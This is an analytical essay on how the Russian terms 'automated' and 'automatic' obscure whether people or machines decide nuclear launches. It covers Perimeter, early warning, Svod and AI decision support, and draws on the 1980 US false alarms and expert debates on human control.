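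The paraphrased Russian is almost certainly *avtomatizirovannaya, no ne avtomaticheskaya*, literally "having been automated, but not self-acting". According to the notes, the first adjective means "requiring human input" and the second means "self-executing". "Requiring human input" is slightly stricter than the Soviet standard *GOST 34.003-90*, which requires only that people and machines do the work together.

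Karakayev's denial is more useful than the word "automated" alone, because it excludes a system that carries orders with nobody taking part. But he was talking about transmitting orders, not about who decides to give them.

The system he meant is probably the automated combat control system (ASBU) of the missile forces, whose fourth generation Altair called "automatic" in 2011. Karakayev and the defence ministry both described this generation in terms of communication. According to DefenceTalk, Karakayev told the newspaper Izvestia that it transmitted alerts digitally, and that communication links mattered more as the launchers aged. In January 2014, according to TASS's *Russia's Strategic Missile Forces upgrade combat control systems*, the defence ministry said that the new system would deliver orders more reliably and let launchers for the Yars missile patrol longer routes, since distance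 would no longer limit them during manoeuvres.

People probably take part in delivering an order only when leaders issue it and when crews receive it, since the Soviet network was already too fast for officers to pass orders on by hand. Karakayev's remark about duty shifts fits this reading, although a crew on duty does not necessarily have anything to decide.

Karakayev may not have been referring to Perimeter. Viktor Khalin, a retired general who worked on the bunker under Mount Kosvinsky Kamen, wrote that the system there could run in both automated and automatic modes. If Khalin is right, Karakayev was describing either the ordinary chain of command alone or how Russia chooses to run its equipment, not everything the equipment can do.

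The missile forces are much more relaxed about machines that guard the missiles. According to Knowt's notes, Karakayev has described how the Typhoon-M uses radar and optical sensors to find saboteurs. The missile division at Kozelsk has remote-controlled guns. The Dym-2 system, which protects launch sites for the Yars and Avangard missiles, has thermal cameras and can fire in salvos. It can work either under human control or autonomously, though it is unclear from the notes whether "autonomously" includes opening fire. Researchers are still trying to train neural networks to tell friend from foe for such robots, so the robots presumably can't yet do it reliably.

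### Detecting a launch and believing it

In March 2022 Russia's early-warning system detected a North Korean missile launch. Sergey Suchkov, the head of the Main Centre for Missile Attack Warning, said that the equipment had worked automatically but that personnel had done the final analysis. According to a passage in Shakirov's report, evidently from the same statement, radars and command posts registered the launch, and personnel then studied the missile's parameters and made "the final decision on the validity of the launch".

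The word "decision" is misleading here because the staff decided from a radar track that the launch was real, which belongs to the assessing step. Nobody was considering a strike in reply. A journalist who shortened the sentence to "personnel made the final decision" would wrongly imply that they had made a decision about nuclear war.

Suchkov's account also has to fit with Ryabikhin's, in which the warning goes out without the operator's approval. Both may be right, because the personnel could make their "final" judgement after the automatic warning has gone up the chain of command, confirming or correcting it rather than holding it back. The example was also an easy one, since a single North Korean missile gave the staff little reason to hurry, whereas hundreds of American ones would leave them a few minutes.

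Some Russian specialists want to give machines more of the assessment. Lieutenant Colonel Andrey Zhuravlev argues that people cannot effectively process all the radar imagery that modern stations produce, and he recommends neural networks for the job. Dmitry Stefanovich, a researcher at the Russian Academy of Sciences, suggests that AI should estimate the scale of an attack, its source and the attacker's possible intentions, and help develop response scenarios. In an article for the Russian International Affairs Council, he also lists the early-warning system among the systems in which Russia uses such technology or plans to.

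These proposals would keep an officer involved but change the information he is given. Stanislav Petrov, who dismissed the false alarm of 1983, could reason for himself about what the Americans might be doing. An officer using Stefanovich's software would start with the computer's estimate of American intentions. He might still disagree with it, but he would need a reason, and perhaps better data than the program had.

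President Putin brought up Petrov on 1 October 2026, at the annual meeting of the Valdai discussion club. He said any algorithm would have classified Petrov's data as an unambiguous reason for an otvetno-vstrechnyi udar, a launch on warning. Telyashev (2026) reports on the Vesti website that Putin said people have an intuition that machines lack and called the limits on military AI a question of human survival.

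He overstated his case, because a programmer could easily write rules that capture Petrov's doubt about such a small attack and require confirmation from radars. The stronger argument for keeping a person is that the next false alarm may differ from the last in a way no programmer has anticipated. Telyashev's report contains no promise from Putin about Russia's own command system, and it opens with his expectation that AI decisions will matter more as armed forces adopt the technology.

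### Deciding and firing

Yury Anoshko, who runs Radio Technical and Information Systems, said that AI could do the mathematics and diagnose faults in a warning station, but people must make the decisions based on its data, because a software error could have "irreversible consequences". He cited the film *Terminator* as a warning. Unlike Suchkov, he was saying what should happen, though as a supplier he would also know a good deal about actual practice.

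The Don-2N radar near Moscow, part of the city's missile defences, can track more than 100 complicated ballistic targets automatically, but operators have to press a button before any interceptor leaves its silo. Missile defence is a severe test for human control because the crew may have only minutes. In 1965 Tkačenko and Fedotov wanted to automate everything from detection to launch for weapons this fast. The Russians seem to have automated all of it except the launch command.

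How much the operator decides, though, depends on when they press the button. They might press it for each interceptor, after looking at the target, or once at the start of a battle, after which the computer would assign interceptors to targets by itself. In the second case, the operator would authorise a defence but not choose what it shoots at. It is unclear from Knowt's notes which is the case.

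Igor Fazletdinov, a Russian military scholar, takes the broadest position, arguing that AI should not exclude people from the control loop of nuclear weapons, however advanced it becomes. Russian military scholars reportedly agree on this for the most part. But the phrase "in the control loop" is as vague here as it is in the control scientists' dictionary.

### Reasons to reassure

The speakers know these systems far better than any foreign analyst, but they also have reasons to sound reassuring. A general who admitted that a program could start a nuclear war would alarm his own country as well as its enemies. Karakayev commands the duty shifts whose future he was discussing, so he was unlikely to tell them in public that software would soon replace them.

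Executives may shape their statements to suit their customers. TASS quoted the head of RTI, a company with a large contract to upgrade Russia's National Defence Control Centre, as saying that "of course" the military did not plan to delegate decisions to AI. He said RTI was building decision-support software to show officers what forces were available and what was happening in the units below them. He would have known what the military had ordered from RTI, but he might well not have known what it had ordered from other companies.

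Russian officers sometimes want retaliation to look unstoppable, as Korobushin probably did when he spoke to Hines in 1992. Karakayev could have hinted at the same thing and perhaps frightened an adversary, but he chose the word that makes the system sound less mechanical. His denial is somewhat more credible because he had something to gain from the other answer.

The speakers' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. In 2022 the defence minister, Sergey Shoigu, approved a concept for weapons that use AI, which the ministry has not published. If it requires people to stay in control, officials who say so may all be repeating one policy. Suchkov's statement is the most useful because he described an actual event, which other records could in principle confirm.

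Stefanovich is more cautious than the officials about the future. He considers a "fully automated" retaliatory strike (in Russian terms, an automatic one) technically possible and thinks that people remain in control for now. He warns that delegating the decision to machines could be considered again if relations between the nuclear powers worsened quickly.

### Automation and "intellectualisation"

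AI has brought another Russian term into these discussions, intellektualizatsiya, which means adding machine learning and similar methods to equipment. It comes from intellekt, the second word of the Russian for "artificial intelligence". The English "intellectualisation" is a poor translation because it normally refers to reasoning about a feeling to avoid having it. "Making a system intelligent" is clearer.

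Vasily Burenok, a retired major general and former head of the defence ministry's 46th research institute, explained the difference between automation and AI in 2021 in Military Thought, the main journal of the Russian General Staff. Fink (2021) reviewed his article in *Russian Thinking on the Role of AI in Future Warfare*, written for the NATO Defense College. Burenok complained that Russian journalists and military writers had a "fashionable tendency" to apply the term AI to automated command systems and almost any object that runs a simple program. He thought this could draw effort away from real AI, which is immeasurably harder to build than even the most complex control system.

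Burenok considers a machine to have AI if it can make decisions under serious uncertainty, from incomplete and mixed information, while the situation keeps changing. It should also learn, and reprogram itself for situations its algorithms did not cover. An automated control system, by contrast, follows procedures written in advance. He thinks this is why automation has helped less with commanding troops than with controlling weapons. No two situations in a war are the same, so nobody can write algorithms for all of them, and the automated system only prepares information for the commander's decision.

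Burenok's distinction is about how the machine works, whereas "automated" and "automatic" indicate whether people take part. The two distinctions are independent, so there are four possible combinations.

| | The machine follows fixed rules | The machine learns and handles new situations |
|---|---|---|
| **People take part (automated)** | Signal, the Soviet system that relayed launch orders to crews | Software that recognises targets and recommends weapons to a commander |
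| **Nobody takes part (automatic)** | The rejected Soviet "combat algorithm", which would have fired the command missiles after a period of silence | A hypothetical system that judged an attack for itself and launched |

A Russian general's statement that his forces are adopting AI does not show whether they are delegating decisions to machines. The rejected Soviet design would have been the most dangerous delegation in the history of Perimeter, and it needed only a timer and a rule, not AI. A command system that uses many neural networks can still leave every decision to people.

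Burenok's definition makes the question more pressing, because it includes making decisions "similar to a person". An intelligent system could therefore take over a commander's work, which an automated system in his sense cannot do because it cannot deal with a situation that nobody foresaw. His list of possible uses includes drawing up control commands as a situation develops, which is closer to a commander's job than anything in the 1965 dictionary's entry on automated troop control. But he wrote that letting even a perfect system plan its own behaviour and change its own algorithms was a "very risky path".

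The missile forces have used the term "artificial intelligence" more loosely. Their 2009 encyclopedia defined military AI as research into models and devices that simulate human intellectual activity, such as perception and logical reasoning. According to Knowt's notes, the forces were already using AI by then in decision support, onboard control systems and expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists. Burenok would probably have called some of this ordinary automation.

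Their later projects were modest. In 2015 researchers at the missile forces' academy proposed a mathematical model for automating the supply of mobile missile units. They calculated that it would make information processing 2.8 times as fast but decisions only 1.3 times as fast, which is consistent with people still making the decisions. It would also double the chance of getting an order through during a nuclear or electronic attack. In 2018 a neural network, first tested on air conditioners, was proposed for predicting when missile-system components would fail.

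In 2021 Matvienko and Uvarov listed eight classes of task for AI in the missile forces. Most concern communications, security, maintenance and guarding. Decision support, for both daily work and "operational combat management", is the only one that comes near a launch decision, and it does not include making the decision.

### What Svod is not

The newest official use of these terms comes from the war in Ukraine, not from the nuclear forces. Dmitry Shcherbinin, the deputy defence minister for digital technology, discussed a system called Svod in a Kommersant interview of 24 November 2026, *II uzhe stal faktorom voennogo prevoskhodstva* ("AI has already become a factor in military superiority"). Svod is a family of linked digital services that gives troops information on subjects such as radio signals, aircraft and engineering works, and lets neighbouring units exchange targets. After a trial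 with one Russian grouping of forces in 2025, all six were using at least part of it by September 2026.

The interviewer noted that Shcherbinin always insists that Svod is not an automated troop control system, and asked what it does not do. Shcherbinin answered that it provides situational awareness and information exchange, "a ne avtomatizirovannoe upravlenie voyskami" ("and not automated control of troops"). Both commanders and ordinary soldiers can use it.

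This might puzzle an English-speaking officer, since many armies use "command and control" for software that shows commanders the battlefield and passes targets between units. Svod also fits the 1965 Soviet dictionary's definition of an automated troop control system well. Shcherbinin seems to be using upravlenie more strictly, to mean directing troops and not just informing their commanders. He may also have an administrative reason, if the ministry has a separate programme under the older name.

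Shcherbinin also talked about AI that analyses the situation. According to a summary of the interview by Infox, a Russian news site, such systems combine data from satellites, open sources and other channels into a constantly updated model, in which algorithms recognise objects and the connections between them. The systems can then recommend weapons according to speed, range, accuracy and cost. He named products of the American companies Palantir and Anduril as examples and said that Russia was introducing similar ones. Infox adds that in most concepts people make the final decision, but it does not attribute this to Shcherbinin.

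The state news agency RIA Novosti made the same system sound quite different. Its headline refers to AI "for taking decisions in battle", and its report begins with AI "that allows decisions to be taken on the battlefield". It quotes Shcherbinin only on resheniya, some of which he says are in combat trials. Resheniya can mean "decisions", but in the computer industry it means "solutions", that is, products. Shcherbinin clearly meant products, because he said that NATO countries use similar ones. Kommersant's own news item describes the technology as AI for analysing the situation.

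RIA's phrase is defensible, since a commander can make decisions with the help of such software. But it is confusing even in Russian, because a reader could easily conclude that Russia is testing machines that decide. A translator who rendered resheniya as "decisions" would then seem to have the deputy minister's support for that conclusion.

### How English reports merge automation with AI

In 2021 the American news site Defense One called automated control systems an "AI-linked concept", apparently summarising *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (Edmonds, Bendett and colleagues, 2021), a broad survey of civilian and military AI from the American research organisation CNA. The phrase is misleading because these systems are decades older than the current interest in AI and would still be automated without it. It is defensible in that Russian planners do want to add AI to their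 command systems.

The impression depends partly on what the writer set out to study, since systems in a survey of AI tend to look like examples of AI. McDermott and Bartles (2020), in *The Russian Military Decision-Making Process & Automated Command and Control*, instead discuss these systems alongside how commanders make decisions, which is how Russian officers have usually thought about them. Specialists on the CNA survey knew the difference between automation and AI. Anya Fink, who co-wrote the survey, published her review of Burenok's complaint six months later.

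Trade and general news reports are less careful. Army Recognition, a website about military equipment, called a Russian system named Acacia-M an "automatic command and control system" in an article that begins with AI and big data. Its own description has the system informing the commander, who then uses it to issue orders to his troops. The adjective and the setting both suggest a machine that commands, while the description is of something more like a very expensive telephone exchange with maps. (The ministry had set aside more than 21 billion roubles for it.)

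The Jamestown Foundation's *Moscow Showcases Breakthrough in Automated Command and Control* distinguishes automation from AI more clearly. It describes a system the Russian army tested in its Tsentr exercise of September 2019. AI analyses the battlefield using big data, the automated system passes several possible solutions to commanders, and the commanders choose. Later events have undermined the article's larger claim that Russian command had become faster than NATO's.

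*How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, a 2026 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), finds that the war in Ukraine exposed the limits of modernising the whole command system from the centre. Russia has since concentrated on separate programs for particular tasks, such as Svod, and on software for drones, which now carry out up to 80 percent of Russian fire missions. This is consistent with Shcherbinin's insistence that Svod is not an automated troop control system. Russia can therefore add AI to its forces while giving less priority to automated control in the older, comprehensive sense, which would seem contradictory to a reader who thinks the two are the same.

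The confusion matters more with nuclear weapons. Fox News reported on a paper in which Samuel Bendett, another author of the CNA survey, discussed how AI might help Russian officials if the political leadership were incapacitated. The article then describes Perimeter as "an automatic nuclear weapons control system". A few lines later it quotes Bendett, who thinks Perimeter's survival implies a preference for "semiautomatic, instead of fully automated, systems". The article mentions AI and uses all three terms within a few sentences, but does little to show that Soviet engineers built Perimeter in the 1980s from radios, sensors and rockets, without needing AI.

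### A glossary for five nuclear powers

Shakirov's first recommendation in 2023 was a shared glossary. He found that the lack of a common language complicated discussions of AI and nuclear weapons both between and within countries, as Burenok's complaint about his own colleagues illustrates. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) already have a joint glossary of key nuclear terms. Shakirov suggested adding a section on AI or, more broadly, on the security of command and control.

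A broader list of terms would be more useful here, because one limited to AI could leave out "automated" and "automatic", which are older than AI and have caused more trouble. NATO's 2001 glossary also leaves them out, so a book written partly for Russian officers lacked the distinction that Karakayev relied on.

Agreeing on definitions would be harder than listing words. If the five states adopted the Russian convention, English-speaking officials would have to give up an everyday meaning of "automated". The states would also need to specify which step of a launch they were describing. Otherwise, each could truthfully call its whole command system automated.

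According to the European Leadership Network, Russians who write about early warning and command mostly publish in military journals, while those who write about arms control publish in international relations journals, and the two groups only occasionally overlap. This is a further obstacle to agreeing on a glossary, because the diplomats who would negotiate it are likely to know the arms control writers better. Shakirov recommended that the five states meet regularly on these questions and try to include AI practitioners.

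## How "automated" can hide delegation to machines, 2018 to 2026

The Russian definition of an automated system requires people to work with machines somewhere in the system, but it does not specify at which step they take part, what they must know when they act, or whether they may refuse. Russia calls its nuclear command system automated, and Karakayev has even denied that it is automatic. It does not follow that a person must decide whether to launch, though readers who have learned the Russian convention can easily draw that conclusion.

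### Taking part and deciding

A bank clerk who tells a customer that the computer has turned down his loan takes part in refusing it, but she hasn't decided anything. To decide, she would need information that might count against the computer's answer, such as his accounts, and permission to approve the loan anyway.

*Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, summarises a United Nations document with a longer list of what states think operators of autonomous weapons need. Operators should have enough information about the weapon and its surroundings, and be able to exercise judgement, limit the targets, and interrupt the system or switch it off. The states were discussing autonomous weapons in general, not nuclear command, but the list is useful here because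 an officer could lack everything on it and still be part of an automated system.

According to Su and colleagues, Russia argues that it is inappropriate to discuss "forms and degrees of human involvement" in autonomous weapons. Russia may simply not want other countries to regulate its weapons, but the word "automated" also leaves out the degree of human involvement.

The US government made a more specific commitment on nuclear weapons in 2022, when it promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using them. The promise covers the steps before and after the decision, but it does not define how freely that human may act.

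### Delegation with people present

The Perimeter bunker is automated whether its officers decide to launch or only carry out someone else's decision. If their secret orders require them to launch as soon as the preset conditions hold, the people who wrote the orders made the decision years earlier, even though an officer is present at the deciding step. If the orders leave the judgement to the officer, he makes the decision himself.

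When launch orders bypass the missile crews, machines carry out the launch, but people still issue the order, so the system as a whole remains "automated". Saltini (2023) compares the five nuclear powers on the UN Security Council in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, and lists "semi-automatic launch order transmission" among the uses that Russian experts see for AI.

A silo crew usually knows little about an attack beyond what is in the order, but it can notice that an order looks wrong, as the command centres that ignored a faulty alert in the 1970s did. Bypassing the crews would leave fewer people able to stop a mistaken launch, although it would still be true that "a human decides".

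Authority given before an attack is the easiest of these arrangements to mistake for human control, because a leader does make a decision. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* explains that putting the forces on high alert would probably also move the command system from regular duty to combat mode. Leaders could loosen their control of the system as part of raising readiness, when their main worry might be how the enemy would interpret the alert. If they also authorised a reserve command post to retaliate, they would be providing for retaliation in case they were killed, without yet deciding to fire. They could withdraw that authority only while their communications with the post still worked, and the loss of those communications is one of the conditions for using it.

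A single system could combine all of this. For example, a president could authorise the reserve post at ten in the evening. If the displays showed at midnight that the conditions held, the officers would launch as their orders required, and the missiles would leave their silos without any action by their crews. Nobody would have been permitted to make a choice after ten o'clock, but the president and the officers would both have taken part, so a Russian engineer would be right to call the system automated.

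### How much difference an officer makes

The word "automated" can cover systems with very different risks of a mistaken launch. Suppose, for illustration, that machines wrongly report that the launch conditions hold once in every 1,000 crises in which the reserve system is on. With no officer, there would be one mistaken launch per 1,000 crises. An officer who stops 90 percent of these errors would reduce the rate to 1 in 10,000, while one who stops only 10 percent would reduce it to about 1 in 1,100.

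| Errors the officer stops | Mistaken launches | Russian term |
|---|---|---|
| No officer | 1 in 1,000 crises | Automatic |
| 10 percent | About 1 in 1,100 | Automated |
| 50 percent | 1 in 2,000 | Automated |
| 90 percent | 1 in 10,000 | Automated |

The best automated system in the table is nine times as safe as the worst, which is hardly safer than the automatic one.

Adding officers helps if they judge independently. If any one of three officers can block a launch, and each independently stops 10 percent of errors, the risk falls to about 1 in 1,400. If each stops 90 percent, it falls to one in a million. But officers in the same bunker watch the same displays and follow the same orders, so whatever convinces one will probably convince the others, and in practice three officers might be little better than one.

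The table also leaves out real attacks. If a false alarm and a real attack look identical on the displays, and the officer has no other information, he cannot refuse one more often than the other. An officer who stopped 90 percent of false alarms would then also fail to retaliate against 90 percent of real attacks, which no general would accept. He can be both cautious and reliable only if he has better information, which is hard to provide in a bunker cut off from its leaders. Planners who can't provide it will probably prefer an obedient officer. This is a reason to suspect that Perimeter's officers would stop closer to 10 percent of false alarms than 90 percent, though nobody has measured it.

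Podvig writes that the ordinary chain of command also calls for "very tight integration" of early warning with command, because there is little time to detect an attack and choose a response. This integration saves minutes, but it can also remove a pause in which somebody might have questioned the warning.

### The American false alarms of June 1980

One could reply that a person who can refuse is a real barrier, whatever the orders require. The best-documented evidence on how officers treat a machine's mistakes comes from the United States. In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, Podvig (2023) reconstructed two false alarms from declassified documents and a Senate report, which differ on some of the times.

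NORAD, the North American warning command, collected data from all the satellites and radars and sent its analysis to three other command centres, including one in the Pentagon and one belonging to Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers. To check that the lines were working, NORAD constantly sent a message that included the number of incoming missiles. Then a 47-cent computer chip began inserting the digit 2 into these messages at random.

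On 28 May 1980, Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and one at a reserve centre in Maryland briefly showed 9,000. Staff at neither site reacted, apparently because they took the numbers for a random fault.

The fault returned on 3 June. At 2:25 a.m. Strategic Air Command's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and eighteen seconds later it showed 200. About two minutes after the first reading, the duty controller sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. NORAD reported that no sensor had detected anything, and the crews shut the engines down but stayed on board. More numbers then appeared at both centres, including 220 missiles shown as having already landed.

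At 2:39 the Pentagon's duty officer called a conference of the command centres at the lowest of three levels. NORAD judged the data false a minute later, and the Senate investigators found that all the command posts were convinced of this. The duty officer still raised the conference to the second level at 2:49, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. Strategic Air Command ended its alert 33 minutes after the first reading, at 2:58.

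Three days later the error happened again, after NORAD had put its computers back in the faulty configuration to try to reproduce it. Strategic Air Command sent its crews to their aircraft a second time. The conference concluded within a few minutes that there was no attack, but Strategic Air Command stayed on alert for another 13 minutes.

Podvig concludes that having a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything". The officers could see satellite and radar data that showed no attack, yet they gave a lot of weight to a display of random numbers. Their checklists had no entry for distrusting the machine, and the officers evidently did not feel free to add one. He also blames the procedures' assumption that the Soviet Union might attack at any minute. He suggests that if a sophisticated AI program had produced the display, calling NORAD might not have helped, because NORAD might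 not have known how the program reached its result.

The incidents also support the reply, perhaps more than Podvig allows. The officers judged the data correctly and fairly quickly. NORAD told the Senate investigators that its equipment sent out false information two or three times a year, and before June 1980 staff had dismissed these errors without recording them. Nobody called the third-level conference, which would have brought in the president. The duty controller risked little by following the checklist, because starting an engine is easy to undo. He might have wanted much better evidence before doing anything that led to a launch.

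But the Americans had advantages that an officer in the Perimeter bunker would lack. They had direct data from some of the sensors, could telephone colleagues at other command centres, and could tell that the 220 missiles reported to have hit their country had not done so. If the bunker officer's checklist also doesn't cover what to do when he distrusts the equipment, he can refuse only by disobeying. Podvig still considers it vital to keep humans in the loop. He thinks that the design of the command network and the assumptions behind its procedures matter more than whether the technology is old or new.

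### Reassurance and alarm in print

It is hard to find published texts that treat a human presence in Russian systems as settling whether decisions are delegated to machines. Comparative studies of AI and nuclear weapons come closest, but they mostly qualify their claims.

Saltini finds that all five nuclear powers regard "complete automation of nuclear decisions" as unacceptable and that Russian experts generally agree that humans should always play a central role. None of the arrangements described above is complete automation, so this finding could mislead by itself. She adds that the nature and extent of human control in Russia are debated, and that it is unclear how far the five countries mean the same thing by "humans in the loop". In her organisation's exercises for experts, some participants, especially younger ones, tended to trust the AI's output. She also observed that leaders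 were more likely to believe the AI when its output matched their own views, so an officer who already expected an attack might be a poor check on a false warning.

Su and colleagues report a "broad consensus" among Russian experts in favour of a human-centred approach, and later write that the five powers have broadly accepted human control as an "implicit norm". But they acknowledge that Russia has no clear official position on AI and nuclear weapons, which weakens the case for such a norm. They are also less reassured than the phrase "implicit norm" suggests. They warn that people may come to accept a machine's suggestions as their own judgement, and that states have not defined which actions must stay under human oversight.

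The American political scientist Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, overstates both the discretion Perimeter gave to officers and how automated it was. In his summary of most accounts, the system looks for a response from the General Staff and, if none comes, transfers launch authority to local commanders. It then fires rockets to notify officers of the order to launch. "Authority" suggests that the commanders may choose whether to launch, but officers who receive an order to launch are not making that decision. His summary also mentions no person firing the rockets, and he contrasts the Soviet system with an American one that a human had to activate. On the best evidence, people had to activate Perimeter too. He presents Perimeter as an example of machine-based decision-making, so he is unlikely to be trying to reassure readers.

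Overstatement is much better documented. A typical case came from a November 2018 interview with Viktor Yesin, a retired colonel general who was chief of the main staff of Russia's missile forces from 1994 to 1996. *Russian Defense Policy's "Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized? (2018)*, a post on an American blog, translates a report on the interview by the news agency Interfax-AVN. Yesin said that Perimeter "is functioning, and it is even improved", but did not explain what had improved. Russian Defense Policy notes that he did not describe how anyone switches it on, or mention sensors that might let it work by itself.

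The British Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) repeated Yesin's remark and then described Perimeter as "an automatic nuclear weapons launcher" that needs no human input. Later that month, the Russian news agency TASS added a similar explanation to its story *Diplomat describes Russia's nuclear arms control system as effective and secure* (2018), writing that Perimeter's key feature is its ability to respond to an attack "automatically".

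Interfax had called the system "automated", at least in the blog's translation. It described Perimeter as one part of a larger system called Link, which also included three Il-86 aircraft for the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. From one of these aircraft, a leader could have sent launch orders through an antenna eight kilometres long. "Automated" could therefore describe a system that included two very different forms of command, a leader giving an order from an aircraft and a rocket broadcasting one after his death.

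### Whether the automatic idea could return

Yesin doubted that Perimeter would be much use because, he said, few Russian missiles would have survived the first strike by the time it worked. He was arguing that Russia should adopt a doctrine of pre-emptive attack if the United States put missiles in Europe, so he had a reason to play down retaliation. (Viktor Murakhovsky, another Russian military commentator, thought the Americans were a long way from deploying such missiles.) But if Russian planners share Yesin's doubt, they have a motive to retaliate sooner, which would leave people less time to assess a warning. People's role in the command system could then shrink even if every part of it kept its staff and its name.

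The diplomat in the TASS story was Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, who was responding to claims that the system was ineffective. He said that its codes and "usage algorithms" were not discussed even in the highest offices. Those algorithms presumably include the rules on whether an officer may refuse. He added that the people responsible make changes as the situation requires. Even an accurate account of the Soviet rules might therefore be out of date.

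In a December 2024 interview with the military newspaper Krasnaya Zvezda, quoted by Su and colleagues, Karakayev said that "replacing a human is currently impractical" in the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is more informative than the word "automated" because it specifies which step remains with a human. But his reason was largely practical. He said that even the AI his forces were introducing for some routine work was not yet "fully studied and worked out", a reason that will weaken as the technology improves. He also said that weapons of such "colossal power" need constant human attention. That reason is more lasting, but an officer who must launch on a signal could also be paying constant attention.

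Stefanovich has warned that automatic retaliation, which he considers technically feasible, could return to the agenda. That is a reasonable fear, since the idea still had support in Moscow in 1985. But he is more worried that officers might come to rely entirely on a machine's analysis to understand a situation. Humans would still assess the attack, make the decision and use the weapons, but they would have no independent basis for questioning that analysis. An enemy who corrupted the machine's data could then mislead the officers. Russian officials could still call such a system "automated", and observers would still see people at every post.

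Stefanovich argued in a later article, *Disruptive Technologies as a Source of Strategic Destabilization* (2025), that AI blurs human responsibility for the use of lethal weapons. He recommended some openness about the chain of decisions between an operator and a weapon, and about how staff use decision-support software, including in early warning. This would help answer the questions that the word "automated" leaves open. But he criticised the United States for pressing its own idea of "meaningful human control" on other countries, especially for nuclear command, which he considers extremely sensitive. Russia could follow his advice by explaining how its officers check a warning, and still keep secret whether the officers in the bunker may refuse to launch.
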